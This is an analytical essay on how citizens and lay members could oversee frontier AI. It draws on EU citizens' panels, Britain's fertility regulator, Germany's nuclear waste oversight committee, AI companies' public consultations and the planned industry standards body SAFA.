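The EU's panels grew out of the Conference on the Future of Europe, a public consultation that the main EU institutions sponsored in 2021 and 2022. Four panels of 200 people, drawn by lot from all 27 member states, deliberated in 24 languages for about six days each. The European Commission then began convening panels of 150 on particular policies. In 2023 it held three, on food waste, virtual worlds and learning mobility, and planned two more for spring 2024, on energy efficiency and hatred.

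A later panel on democratic resilience, made up of about 150 people from the 27 member states, met for three sessions over three months and gave the Commission 23 recommendations, The Brussels Times reported. More than 500 local events and an online platform collected further contributions. AI was one of about ten subjects, alongside media literacy, social media, inequality and crisis preparedness, so the members could not have examined any one question about AI in much depth in three sessions. The Commission said the recommendations would inform its work on democratic resilience, which leaves it free to choose which ones to use.

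These panels recur, but each one starts with new members, and no citizens' council links one to the next. They also have no formal legal basis, as El Herfi and colleagues note, so the Commission can stop holding them without repealing anything. The Commission also picks the subjects, so a panel on whether it is too lenient with AI companies will happen only if the Commission wants one.

Nicolaidis, Lafont and colleagues debate a permanent alternative in the online forum *Representing European citizens*. In the opening essay, Nicolaidis complains that the wider public largely ignored the Conference on the Future of Europe, and that its organisers chose the topics, facilitators and selection method without transparency. The panels had little connection to national parliaments, the media or social movements, and in her view resembled very large focus groups. Panel members wrote to the European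 Parliament's petitions committee that their influence was unclear. Nicolaidis campaigns for a permanent assembly, so she has an interest in pointing out the panels' failings, but the members' letter is harder to discount.

Scale explains part of the problem. Seven Ostbelgien assemblies of 25 to 50 people have included between one in 460 and one in 230 residents, so many families there will know someone who took part. A European panel of 150 includes about one person in three million. Almost everyone else can learn of it only through the news, which rarely covers an advisory panel on ten subjects.

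### The proposal for a European Citizens' Assembly

*The European Citizens' Assembly* (Berg, Chwalisz and colleagues, 2023) proposes a standing body of several hundred people that would share power with the existing EU institutions. A visible annual lottery could draw a pool of perhaps 50,000 people, from which the assembly would take its members. A third of the seats would change hands every four months, so a full term would last a year. The assembly would travel around Europe instead of settling in Brussels, and would work with citizens' assemblies in cities, regions and member states.

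They argue for permanence mainly because the Commission can currently choose when to consult citizens and on what, and they say a standing assembly would end this cherry-picking. Nicolaidis adds that the assembly would need its own budget to remain independent, and that it could monitor the other institutions as well as advise them. In the same forum, Lafont and Urbinati argue that citizens' assemblies should have no decision-making power.

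The proposal is least definite about the assembly's power, which is what it most needs to specify. Berg and colleagues insist that the assembly must be more than advisory, because otherwise it would raise false expectations, but they accept that it could not bind the EU on its own, since no existing EU institution can. They suggest several legal routes, from an agreement between the institutions to a revision of the treaties. An agreement would be easier to obtain but would depend on the institutions' continued goodwill, while a treaty revision would be far more secure but much harder to achieve. The duty to reply poses the same dilemma in Belgium, with fewer governments involved.

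### What would carry over to AI

A body on AI could copy Ostbelgien's permanent secretariat, staggered terms and council of former members with little change. The council's control of the agenda would also be valuable, but designers may be tempted to leave it out. In Frazier's plan for a council on model constitutions, for example, a federal testing body has the power to reconvene the members early. The testers would probably notice a new capability first, but they might miss a change in public concern that called for a fresh decision.

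Pace is a more serious difficulty. Ostbelgien holds about one assembly a year. Waiting four months for a first reply may be tolerable for a question about acceptable risk, but it would be too slow for deciding whether a company should release a particular model next week. A standing body on AI would have to concentrate on rules that outlast individual models, or use a much faster procedure for individual decisions.

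The Ostbelgien assemblies make recommendations to a parliament that can carry them out, because their topics normally have to fall within the Community's powers. The assembly on digitalisation therefore proposed measures such as information events for parents and accessible services for older people. If its members had wanted to limit the training of frontier models, the parliament could have debated the idea and given a reasoned reply, but it could not have acted on it. Several companies and governments make the relevant decisions about frontier AI, and no single legislature can require all of them to respond.

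A national citizens' assembly would at least have a single parliament to address, and that parliament could require developers in its jurisdiction to respond too. Without such a law, the assembly would depend on each developer's promise to reply. A developer could withdraw that promise whenever the questions became inconvenient, just as a parliament could drop a duty that exists only in its own rules of procedure.

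## Lay members on regulators, and whether AI safety institutes could have them

Lay members of a regulator, the outsiders on its board, vote on decisions that have legal force, whereas a citizens' assembly depends on a parliament or a company to act on its recommendations. British law gives lay members a majority on the authority that regulates fertility treatment. Germany has a weaker arrangement for its search for a nuclear waste site, in which citizens picked partly by lot can read the files but have no power to decide. Either arrangement could be adapted for AI, but governments set up the AI safety institutes, which test advanced models, without a decision-making board for lay members to join.

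### A lay majority on Britain's fertility authority

The birth of the first IVF baby in 1978 raised worries in Britain about the social and legal effects of assisted reproduction. The government appointed a committee under Mary Warnock, which proposed a regulatory system in 1984. A 1990 Act established the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses fertility clinics and research on human embryos.

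*Schedule 1 The Authority*, the part of the Act that deals with membership, bars three groups from serving as chair or deputy chair: current and former registered doctors, people who have been concerned with keeping or using eggs, sperm or embryos outside the body, and people who have been directly concerned with commissioning or funding research of that kind. People from these groups must make up at least a third, but fewer than half, of the other members. An authority of 12, with a chair, a deputy and ten others, would therefore have exactly four members from these groups and eight lay members, including the chair and deputy.

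The words "or has been" prevent a fertility doctor from retiring and then taking the chair as an outsider. The minimum of a third guarantees that some members have worked in the field.

The HFEA's *Standing orders* (2026) define a lay member by the same three exclusions. "Lay" here means from outside the field, so a barrister or a bishop would qualify. The health secretary appoints every member. The lay majority can therefore claim to be independent of the clinics, but it can't claim to resemble the population, as a group chosen by lottery can.

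The majority is also less secure in a particular meeting than on the full board. If professionals outnumber lay members at a board meeting, the chair may block a vote but does not have to. The two committees that take the most important licensing decisions have no lay quota in their membership rules, and each can act with three members present, so the rules would allow three professionals to decide a case. The chair of the HFEA, who must be lay, appoints the members of both committees, which makes such a meeting less likely but doesn't rule it out. To keep lay members in the majority, a law on AI would need to apply the rule to every group that can take a decision.

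### How the authority licenses

Much of the HFEA's licensing work never reaches its lay members. A panel of employees handles routine cases, and the Licence Committee, which has up to seven members, takes the complex or controversial ones. When officials are unsure where a case belongs, they are supposed to send it to the employee panel.

The Licence Committee normally decides from written documents. Its members read the clinic's application, an inspector's recommendation and usually three years of the clinic's licensing history. Members may not abstain, and a simple majority decides. If the vote is tied, the clinic does not get its licence. The committee must give reasons for each decision.

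Experts advise the committee but do not vote with it. A legal adviser attends every meeting, and the chair can bring in a clinical or scientific one. Advisers may stay for the private deliberations and step in if they think the committee is about to make an error. Similarly, the HFEA's scientific advisory committee can have up to 11 outside experts, but only the HFEA members on it can vote.

This is a sensible way to let people without technical training take technical decisions, but it is biased towards accepting expert advice. When the Licence Committee rejects an adviser's advice, it must record why and send that explanation to the parties. The rule protects clinics from arbitrary decisions, but it makes disagreeing with an expert more work than agreeing. That may be enough to keep lay members quiet if they already feel less confident.

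### Mitochondrial donation

The HFEA's best-known recent decisions concern mitochondrial donation. Mitochondria supply a cell's energy and carry a little DNA of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can cause severe disease. To avoid passing them on, embryologists can move the nuclear DNA from the mother's egg into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria, either before fertilisation (maternal spindle transfer) or just after (pronuclear transfer). The child is genetically related to both parents but also carries a small amount of the donor's DNA.

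Independent groups examined the science, ethics and law of the treatment over many years, and the HFEA held a public dialogue on it in 2012. Parliament passed regulations allowing both techniques in February 2015. The HFEA still told clinics to wait until it had considered the findings of an expert panel, which recommended cautious use in 2016. The HFEA's members accepted that advice the same year.

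According to HFEA's *Regulating mitochondrial donation*, a clinic needs approval from two committees. It first asks the Licence Committee to add mitochondrial donation techniques to its licence. It normally does this only once, but it must return if it wants to change its embryologists. It then applies to the Statutory Approvals Committee for each patient. HFEA's *UK's independent expert panel recommends cautious adoption of mitochondrial donation in treatment* sets out what each committee has to judge.

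| Stage | Who decided | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Regulations, 2015 | Parliament | Should the law allow the treatment at all? |
| Scientific review, 2016 | Expert panel | Is the evidence good enough to start using it in patients? |
| Adoption, 2016 | HFEA members, with a lay majority | Should the HFEA accept the panel's advice and take applications? |
| Clinic's licence | Licence Committee | Are the clinic's staff, equipment and surroundings suitable? |
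| Individual approval | Statutory Approvals Committee | Is there a particular risk of faulty mitochondrial DNA, and a significant risk that it would make a child seriously ill or disabled? |

The expert panel and the Licence Committee dealt mainly with technical questions. The last question is only partly technical. Geneticists can estimate how likely a child is to inherit a fault and what usually follows, but deciding whether the risk is "significant" or the illness "serious" means judging how bad an outcome has to be to justify an experimental treatment, and doctors have no special authority on that.

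The HFEA also made a value judgement when it appeared to be taking scientific advice. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to HFEA decision to permit the clinical use*, David Clancy, a lecturer at Lancaster University, argued that the HFEA must have put a value on the treatment's benefit, because the treatment carried some risk. Faulty mitochondria might be carried over with the mother's DNA and multiply in the child. A woman could avoid the disease altogether by using a donor's egg or adopting, so the benefit of the treatment was a child genetically related to her. A lay majority has as good a claim as a panel of embryologists to vote on how much risk to the child that benefit is worth.

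Even so, elected politicians made the largest ethical decision, which was whether to allow the treatment at all. The HFEA's lay members applied a test that Parliament had written. This arrangement partly addresses the worry about giving power to unelected people, but it requires a legislature willing to write the test first.

The HFEA approved the first clinic, in Newcastle, in 2017. By 1 July 2025, its Statutory Approvals Committee had approved 35 patients (HFEA, 2025), and the treatment had led to eight births. Approving patients one at a time was slow, but the committee could have refused the next applicant if the first children had been ill. An AI model can reach millions of people on the day it is released, so a regulator would have to require release in stages to have the same chance to stop.

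### Whether lay members change decisions

The committee had approved every mitochondrial donation application it considered up to 31 October 2021, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department of Health and Social Care*. The lay members may have just gone along with the clinic, but it is equally possible that the clinic knew the statutory test and applied only for patients who plainly met it. A committee can have a lot of influence without refusing anyone if applicants shape their cases to satisfy it.

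The published record cannot settle the matter. The HFEA's minutes do not usually say who made a comment or how each member voted. The full board meets in public and posts recordings on its website, so a researcher could count how often lay members speak there and note what they speak about. But the Licence Committee meets in private, and its members must keep its deliberations confidential. The code of conduct also forbids them to comment publicly on a committee's behalf without permission from two chairs.

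Lay members may also come to think like the experts. They can serve repeated three-year terms, and those on the Licence Committee attend regular training on the law and on fertility treatment. Training makes them more competent, but the regulator provides or organises it, and its staff also write many of the papers members read. This risk is lower in citizens' assemblies because they disband or rotate their members quickly.

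Regulators could find out more at little cost. A regulator could publish how many lay and professional members voted each way, without naming them. It could also give old, anonymised cases to an all-professional panel and compare its verdicts with those of the mixed committee. If the two groups nearly always agreed, the lay seats might still make decisions more acceptable to the public, but it would be hard to argue that they changed the outcomes. A new AI regulator could build in both checks from the start, before its members and staff got used to working without them.

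### Germany's nuclear waste board

Germany needs a site that can hold highly radioactive waste for a million years. For decades, governments favoured a salt dome at Gorleben in Lower Saxony. Secrecy and falsified expert reports destroyed public trust in that choice (Deuker, 2026, *Endlager gesucht*, ZDF), and the project cost 2.1 billion euros. The Site Selection Act, which governs the new search, therefore sets up a watchdog, the Nationales Begleitgremium (National Citizens' Oversight Committee).

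Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages' *Besetzung des Nationalen Begleitgremiums* (2019), a legal paper by the German parliament's research service, explains how the committee's 18 seats are filled. The two chambers of parliament elect 12 recognised public figures. The environment minister appoints the other six, who are citizens nominated through a public participation process, and two of them must represent the younger generation. Members may serve up to three three-year terms. They may not sit in a federal or state parliament or government, or have an economic interest in the site search or in waste disposal "in the broadest sense".

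The six citizens are chosen by a mixture of lottery and election, described in the organisers' report on the 2022–2024 round, nexus Institut's *Auswahl und Benennung von Bürger\*innen als Mitglieder im Nationalen Begleitgremium*. The institute wrote to about 14,400 people in 67 municipalities and telephoned some 3,000 more. About 1,200 of them, or 7%, were interested. After a draw balanced by sex, age and region, 155 people attended both days of a forum in Berlin in February 2023, where they heard from the agencies running the search. Of these, 58 stood for election to a smaller electoral body, and the participants chose 38.

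That body met in Fulda a month later, joined by a few people with earlier experience of the committee, to fill three of the six seats. Thirteen people stood. Two run-offs for the woman's seat produced no winner, so the organisers drew lots.

Members chosen this way had to answer the invitation, stand for election twice and persuade other citizens to vote for them. The process probably selects people willing to do three years of unpaid or modestly paid reading, which a pure lottery would not. It also favours confident speakers, so the committee resembles the population less closely than the first draw did.

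Attendance fell between elections. In Fulda, 40 of the 42 people entitled to vote attended. The woman elected there later resigned and her substitute was unavailable, so 24 people chose a replacement at an online meeting. When the electoral body met again in September 2024 to fill the other three seats, 23 of 43 came. Former members of the electoral body have formed a voluntary network as a sounding board for the citizens on the committee. The network gives these citizens someone to report to, which the HFEA's lay members do not have.

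The 12 public figures are a different sort of outsider. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Wahl zum Nationalen Begleitgremium für die Endlager-Standortauswahl* (2025) lists the people whom three party groups nominated before a vote in December 2025. Half had been members of a parliament or ministers, including a former federal minister responsible for reactor safety. The others included a bishop, a sociologist, a radiochemist and a groundwater specialist. The law bars serving politicians from the committee but lets them join once they have left office, whereas the HFEA's rules bar both current and former doctors from being its chair.

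### Access to files without a vote

The committee can question those running the search and demand answers, publish opinions and make recommendations to parliament, but it cannot choose a site, stop the search or overrule an agency. A federal company, the BGE, looks for the site under the supervision of a federal office, and parliament closes each of the search's three phases by passing a law.

The committee has no vote, but its members may inspect all files and documents in the search, under a statutory rule quoted in BGE (2019), an agreement between the company and the committee. Nationales Begleitgremium's *4. Tätigkeitsbericht* (2024) calls regular file inspection a cornerstone of the committee's work, and reports that the committee has used it to examine the management and research of both the company and the supervising office. The committee discusses current issues in public about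 once a month and usually shows the meetings on YouTube, according to Nationales Begleitgremium's *The Committee* (2025), although its specialist groups meet in private.

The right has led to disagreement about what members may do with what they read. BGE's *Stellungnahme zur Erwiderung auf das D. Kurzgutachten* (2022) defended the company's confidentiality agreements with members and argued that whoever wants to disclose data must judge whether the data are confidential. In practice, this meant the members and those acting for them. A citizen with no legal training must then decide whether a geological report contains a secret, and a cautious person will say nothing. A clearer rule would make the company mark confidential passages in advance and let an independent person settle disputes.

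By October 2026 the company had narrowed the search to less than 5% of Germany's area, and it has to name a few regions by the end of 2027. Jürgen Rüffer, whom the electoral body chose in Fulda, told Deuker that the search was as transparent as it could be, and that secrecy would return if nobody kept watch. His view is only modest evidence, because he is judging the success of his own committee. The harder test will come when people in particular regions learn that their region is on the list.

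Conflict-of-interest rules are stricter for bodies whose votes have consequences than for bodies that only observe. The parliamentary research service concluded that if someone sat on the committee in breach of the rules on economic interests, this would not normally make the later decisions on a site unlawful, because the committee takes no decisions that affect the choice. Under the HFEA's much stricter rules, if a member with a declared interest in a licence takes part in deciding on it, the decision generally has no effect.

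If the body did make decisions, its six citizens could never outvote the other 12 members. This hardly matters for asking questions, since one stubborn member with access to the files can discover a problem and raise it in public. Lay members would need a majority to have the final say on a licensing body, but a few seats can be enough for inspections.

### What the AI safety institutes are

The British government set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023 as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In the United States, the Commerce Department placed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) within its National Institute of Standards and Technology. Both governments created their institutes administratively, to test models and develop technical knowledge and guidance. Neither government gave its institute the power to license models or a governing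 board to exercise that power.

A unit of this kind has a director who answers to ministers or senior officials. A minister could appoint lay advisers without passing a law and let them read the institute's test results. This would be useful, but the same minister could dismiss them or stop sending them papers. The advisers would also see only what the institute had. The German committee mostly inspects the files of public bodies, whereas the most important documents about frontier AI belong to private companies. An advisory group could not demand those documents without a statute that overrode the companies' claims to commercial secrecy.

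Giving lay members voting seats would require much more, because seats on a body that cannot refuse anything would give the public the appearance of control over frontier AI but little actual control. The HFEA's members have power because a clinic needs a licence to operate, so a refusal stops the work. A legislature that wanted the same for AI would first have to decide which activities need a licence, such as training or releasing a model above a certain level of capability.

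### What a law would have to settle

The simplest design would leave the testing institute as it is and create a separate licensing board above it, independent of the department. The institute's staff would do the job of the HFEA's inspectors. They would report what a model can do and recommend a decision, and the board would decide. Frazier's plan for a council on model constitutions separates citizens from the federal testers in a similar way. But developers that now give testers access voluntarily might become more guarded once they could lose a licence over the results, so the law would have to make access compulsory.

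An AI safety institute with lay members would also need a definition of "lay" suited to AI. The fertility rules translate fairly well, since a law could exclude anyone who has worked for a developer of frontier models, helped to build such a model or funded such work. But Germany's ban on any economic interest in the broadest sense would be unworkable if a court read it literally, because anyone with a pension probably owns a small part of several AI companies, and many people use AI products in their jobs. A sensible rule would allow ordinary pension savings and forbid direct holdings above a stated sum. It would also restrict members from joining a developer for some years after they leave, since the prospect of a well-paid job can influence them as much as shares can.

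The penalty for breaking the rules would be harder to apply to AI. Cancelling a fertility licence because a member had a conflict of interest can stop treatment that has not yet happened. But once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cancelling the permission does not recall the copies. An AI board would therefore need someone other than its members to check their interests before each vote.

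Security clearance is a further problem, because some test results show how useful a model would be for cyberattacks or biological weapons. If the government decides who gets clearance, it can exclude a member whose opinions it dislikes, so the law should state the permitted grounds for refusal and allow an appeal. Vetting would also distort a lottery, because people with family abroad, debts or a criminal record would probably fail more often. Organisers could replace them with people of the same age, sex and education, but the replacements would not share the trait that led to the refusal. One solution would be to let every member vote on the general rules, which requires less secret material, and require clearance only for those who decide on particular models.

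Paying lay members is easier. The fertility Act allows a salary for the chair and fees and allowances for the other members, which the health secretary sets with the Treasury's approval. Someone with a job may be able to manage the workload. The Statutory Approvals Committee usually meets 12 times a year, with up to five members at each meeting from a pool of up to ten, so each member of a full pool would attend about six meetings if five sat at every one. It can also meet at short notice by telephone or video. Such a pool would suit AI, where several companies might apply in the same month and none for the next two. If fees are too low, though, the lay seats will go to retired people and those whose employers can spare them.

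Ministers appoint every member of the HFEA, which is tolerable when the government has no great stake in any one clinic. Governments have a larger stake in AI because they buy it, hope it will make their economies grow, and compete to attract AI companies. They would be tempted to fill the lay seats with people who share those hopes. Germany's mixture of lottery and election would make that harder, provided the minister had to appoint whomever the citizens nominated. Professionals could still be guaranteed at least a third of the seats, as they are at the HFEA, and the chair could be chosen from the citizen members.

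## Public consultations run by AI companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all asked members of the public how AI should behave. These companies train the models themselves, so they can act on the answers without waiting for a government. But the people they asked had no vote on the companies' decisions, unlike the lay members of Britain's fertility authority, and no company had to consult the public again. Meta's Oversight Board is more permanent, but its members are experts. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are now planning a joint standards body, apparently without seats for the public.

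### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to collect principles for an AI constitution from about 1,000 Americans. Anthropic trained a model on those principles and compared it with one that followed the constitution its own staff had written. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* reports that the model trained on the public's principles gave less biased answers in some areas. Landemore, a political theorist who helps design citizens' assemblies, treats the result as evidence that public input can make a model better as well as more legitimate.

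One comparison shows little more than that consulting the public can improve a model. Another thousand Americans might have proposed worse principles, and Anthropic's staff might have achieved the same improvement by rewriting a few of their own. A company that consults people only because it improves the model also has no reason to continue once its staff can do as well without them. The democratic case for consultation doesn't depend on results in this way, since voters keep the vote after an election that turns out badly. Advocates of a standing body would therefore be unwise to rely heavily on bias scores.

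The experiment is more interesting as a way to measure citizens' influence. An AI company can train one model on the citizens' principles and another on the staff's, then put the same questions to both. If the answers hardly differ, the citizens changed little. A council that chose model constitutions, as Frazier proposes, could publish such a comparison after every decision. Ostbelgien has no close equivalent, because nobody can run the region both with and without its citizens' assemblies.

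### OpenAI's grants

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began in 2023 with Democratic Inputs to AI, a programme that funded 10 teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to build prototypes of ways to gather public views on the use of AI. The programme was meant to produce consultation methods rather than decisions about ChatGPT. This was a reasonable start because nobody had much experience of consulting people about a chatbot used all over the world, but its value depended on OpenAI using the methods afterwards.

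Landemore, who advised the programme, complains that it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could have supported. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026. She wants the companies to spend much more on public deliberation, so she is not a neutral judge, but she did see the programme from the inside. OpenAI later sought public input on its Model Spec, its equivalent of a constitution for its models. OpenAI again convened the consultation and decided what to change.

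### Meta's Community Forums

Meta has organised the largest deliberations. In 2022 it worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a research consultancy, to bring together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries. They met online in small groups to discuss bullying and harassment in Meta's virtual reality products. Each country had about 200 participants on average, roughly as many as the American deliberation on AI policy that the Stanford lab held in 2025.

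Two more forums, in 2023 and 2024, dealt with generative AI. Each had more than 1,000 participants from several countries in the West and the Global South. The subjects included how transparent chatbots should be with users, how they should handle cultural sensitivities, and how long companies should keep data.

Group discussion matters because people often change their minds when they hear objections. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, describes how Taiwan's government recruited 447 people by text-message lottery in 2024 to discuss online how platforms should deal with deepfake investment scams. Many initially wanted to make platforms disclose how their algorithms work, but support for this fell by 27.5 points after they weighed the trade-offs. Nearly nine in ten backed a requirement to detect and label AI-generated content.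 The size of the shift doesn't prove that the later opinion was wiser, but it suggests that a survey taken before the discussion would have been a poor guide to what people would accept on reflection.

The Taiwanese government put the participants' concerns into an anti-fraud law within months. Meta could have changed its own products at least as quickly, but Landemore describes its AI forums as one-off pilots that measured sentiment, and she wants Meta to turn them into a standing global institution. Rose, who worked on the programme at Meta, is more positive and reports that it has grown into a consortium of several companies that asks people around the world how to design AI. This is an improvement because a consortium can continue if one company loses interest, but its members may still prefer questions whose answers would require little change from them.

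### Interviews with 81,000 users

In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages within one week. The users described, among other things, how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for. Completing as many interviews in that time would have required more than 1,100 human interviewers, each doing ten a day.

The speed is impressive, and it removes a common excuse for not consulting the public about a technology that changes every few months. But the interviewees were all customers. The sample excluded people who have lost work to AI or refuse to use it, and an overseer would particularly want to hear from them. The interviewees also did not hear one another's arguments, as participants in Meta's forums did.

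Using a model to gather or summarise opinions can also distort them. Landemore cites an investigation in which The Economist compared the apparent values of 25 leading AI models with the World Values Survey, which covers people in 88 countries. The models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's, and some models were more secular or more individualist than any society in the survey. She warns that such models could reduce the world's moral opinions to those of one narrow culture if nobody checked them. A company could test for this fairly cheaply by asking people from the countries concerned to summarise a random sample of transcripts, then comparing their summaries with the model's.

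Anthropic reached about 80 times as many people in 2025 as in 2023, but gave them less influence. In 2023 it used the participants' principles directly to train a model, whereas in 2025 people described how they used AI and what they hoped for from it, and Anthropic was free to decide what to conclude.

### Who wrote Claude's constitution of 2026

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude. Landemore criticises the company for writing it the same way as the old one, with a small internal team that consulted Claude and a few outside experts. The tens of millions of people who use Claude had no part in it. She thinks the 2023 experiment showed that including them was practical, and asks Anthropic to open the next revision to the public.

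By her account, Anthropic did consult outsiders, so the disagreement is over which outsiders and how many. Specialists in ethics or law can find contradictions that even a large group of ordinary users would miss. But a company that picks its own advisers can avoid those who would object most strongly, and a handful of experts cannot say what risks or compromises the public would accept.

A small drafting team has some advantages. A model constitution is partly a technical document, because a vague principle may produce behaviour that nobody intended, and staff need to be able to correct it quickly. Large groups also tend to write long lists. These are good reasons for employees to write the drafts, but weaker reasons for letting them choose between drafts that embody different values, which a panel could do without writing any of the text.

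Landemore accepts that a consultation through the companies' own platforms would have limited legitimacy, because the users may not represent humanity. She replies that most early democratic constitutions excluded women, and that later generations corrected this instead of declaring the constitutions void. The comparison is only partly helpful, because women who campaigned for the vote could put pressure on elected politicians, and most constitutions had an amendment procedure. People whom Anthropic leaves out of a consultation can complain or stop using Claude, but they have no procedure for changing its constitution.

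### Meta's Oversight Board

The company-made body closest to a permanent one is the Oversight Board, which Facebook, now Meta, set up in 2020 to review its decisions about what people may post. Meta pays for the Board through a trust, and Stanger puts the total funding at more than $200 million. The Board's rulings on individual posts bind the company, but its recommendations on wider policy are only advice. Although it is a standing body, it is not a citizen body, because its members are experts who were not chosen by lot.

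In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg ended Meta's fact-checking and rewrote its rules on speech. According to Stanger, he did not consult or warn the Board. This showed the limits of the arrangement, since the Board could still decide whether a particular post broke the rules, but Meta had replaced many of those rules.

Judges also apply law that parliament makes and can change without their permission, which might serve as a defence of Meta. But voters can remove a parliament that makes bad laws, and Meta's users cannot remove Zuckerberg. Stanger concludes that a company which creates its own overseer also decides what the overseer may review and for how long.

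Rose, writing in June 2026, still called the Board a vital proof of concept because it had spent six years judging complex questions that companies struggle to settle by themselves. He and Stanger are talking about different achievements. The Board's record suggests that a company will accept outsiders' decisions on individual cases, even when it dislikes some of them. It is much weaker evidence that a company would let outsiders write its general rules, which a citizen council on model constitutions would need the power to do.

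The Danish Board of Technology chose its own subjects but lost its funding, while the Oversight Board was well funded but had no say over its remit. A citizen body on AI would need both secure funding and a say over what it examines.

### What would turn a consultation into oversight

A consultation becomes oversight when the company can no longer decide each time whether to hold it, what to ask, what to disclose, whether to reply and whether to pay for it. The consultations run by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all fell well short of this standard, though some came closer than others.

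Meta's forums were the closest to a regular schedule, with one each year from 2022 to 2024, but Meta could stop holding them at any time. Anthropic and OpenAI each ran separate exercises with different purposes. For AI, tying panels to events would probably work better than tying them to dates, because a panel that meets on the same date each year may meet only after the company has made an important decision. A company might have to call a panel before it adopts a new constitution, for example, or before it releases a model above a stated level of capability.

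Control of the agenda is harder for a company to give up. Anthropic's participants in 2023 had the most freedom, because they proposed principles instead of answering a list of questions, but they could not choose to discuss whether Anthropic should build a particular model. Stanger points out that in April 2026 Anthropic withheld its most capable model from general release and offered it to some 50 vetted partners. She accepts that this may have been responsible, but objects that one private firm made the decision alone. A citizen panel would most need the right to choose its own subject for decisions of this size. The citizens' council in Ostbelgien originally had that right.

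A panel could give an opinion on whether a chatbot should reveal that it is a machine with little more than a good briefing, but to judge whether Anthropic was right to withhold a model, it would need to know what the model could do and how reliable the tests were. Participants in a company consultation generally know only what the organisers tell them, whereas members of Germany's nuclear waste committee can read the files.

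The easiest reform would be a duty to reply publicly to every recommendation, as parliament's committees do in Ostbelgien. Anthropic could also have trained models with and without a disputed principle and shown people the difference. OpenAI's grants paid for prototypes, and repeating any of the other exercises depended on a company deciding to spend again. A trust like the one that funds the Oversight Board would remove that dependence.

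A panel that met all five conditions still could not stop a release. It could embarrass the company over a bad decision, and it could give a regulator grounds to act if its members found something serious. A law would protect the panel's rights best, and the next best protection would be a contract that outsiders can enforce.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 15 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that the biggest AI companies were working on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to people familiar with the plan. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority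 for Frontier AI (SAFA).

The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) lists SAFA's expected tasks as setting standards for pre-release tests and for reporting safety incidents, and certifying outside auditors. The companies had not said how SAFA would enforce any of this.

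The companies had originally wanted more public authority behind the scheme. In July, Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body. Developers would submit models for tests of their capacity for cyberattacks, biological harm and deception, and would eventually have to pass these tests to release a model in the United States. The White House drafted an executive order for a body with federal oversight, but it did not win enough support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, attributes this to public opposition from Zuckerberg and from Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything further.

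The early reports mention no public seats. The names under discussion for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser include Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI, Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Others are an investor and two well-known AI safety researchers, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano. 李 reports that the working group had not yet approached everyone on the list, though ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports approaches to Krishnan and Prabhakar. The candidates are capable and know government or the technology well, but none would serve as an ordinary citizen.

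The companies had not settled the membership rules either, so they could still add public seats. They could give lay members a majority, as the British fertility authority does, and choose some of them by lottery.

Lay members would be useful because the three companies, though rivals, share some interests. Each gains if SAFA catches another cutting corners, so they will watch each other more closely than Meta watched itself, which is an advantage over the Oversight Board. However, all three would benefit from lenient standards, or from standards that new competitors cannot afford to meet. 李 reports that some people in the industry already fear that SAFA will shut out developers of open-source models. A member of the public with no shares in any of the companies would have less reason to accept either kind of standard.

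The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, also supervises FINRA. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) argues that self-regulation by brokers works only because of this supervision, and that the developers would fund SAFA without any such oversight. If a developer ignored an unwelcome finding, SAFA might have few sanctions beyond bad publicity or expulsion. It would also have no power over companies that never joined. The planners do not expect to include Meta in the first round of evaluations, and Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards.

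SAFA could do more for public oversight by supplying information than by offering a few seats. The working group is still discussing whether SAFA should test models itself or leave this to CAISI, the federal testing centre, which some in the industry consider short of money and expertise. If SAFA runs tests, it will hold results from several competing developers. An independent citizen panel with a right to those results, or to honest summaries of them, could ask why one company released a model that another would have held back.

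### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, five days after the report on SAFA, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended but did not sign. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that it imposes no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance.

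Each company is supposed to set up four layers of control. The signatories and the administration's AI task force set some dates at a meeting on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| Layer | Task | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including any unintended hacking | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
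| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess the controls independently | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
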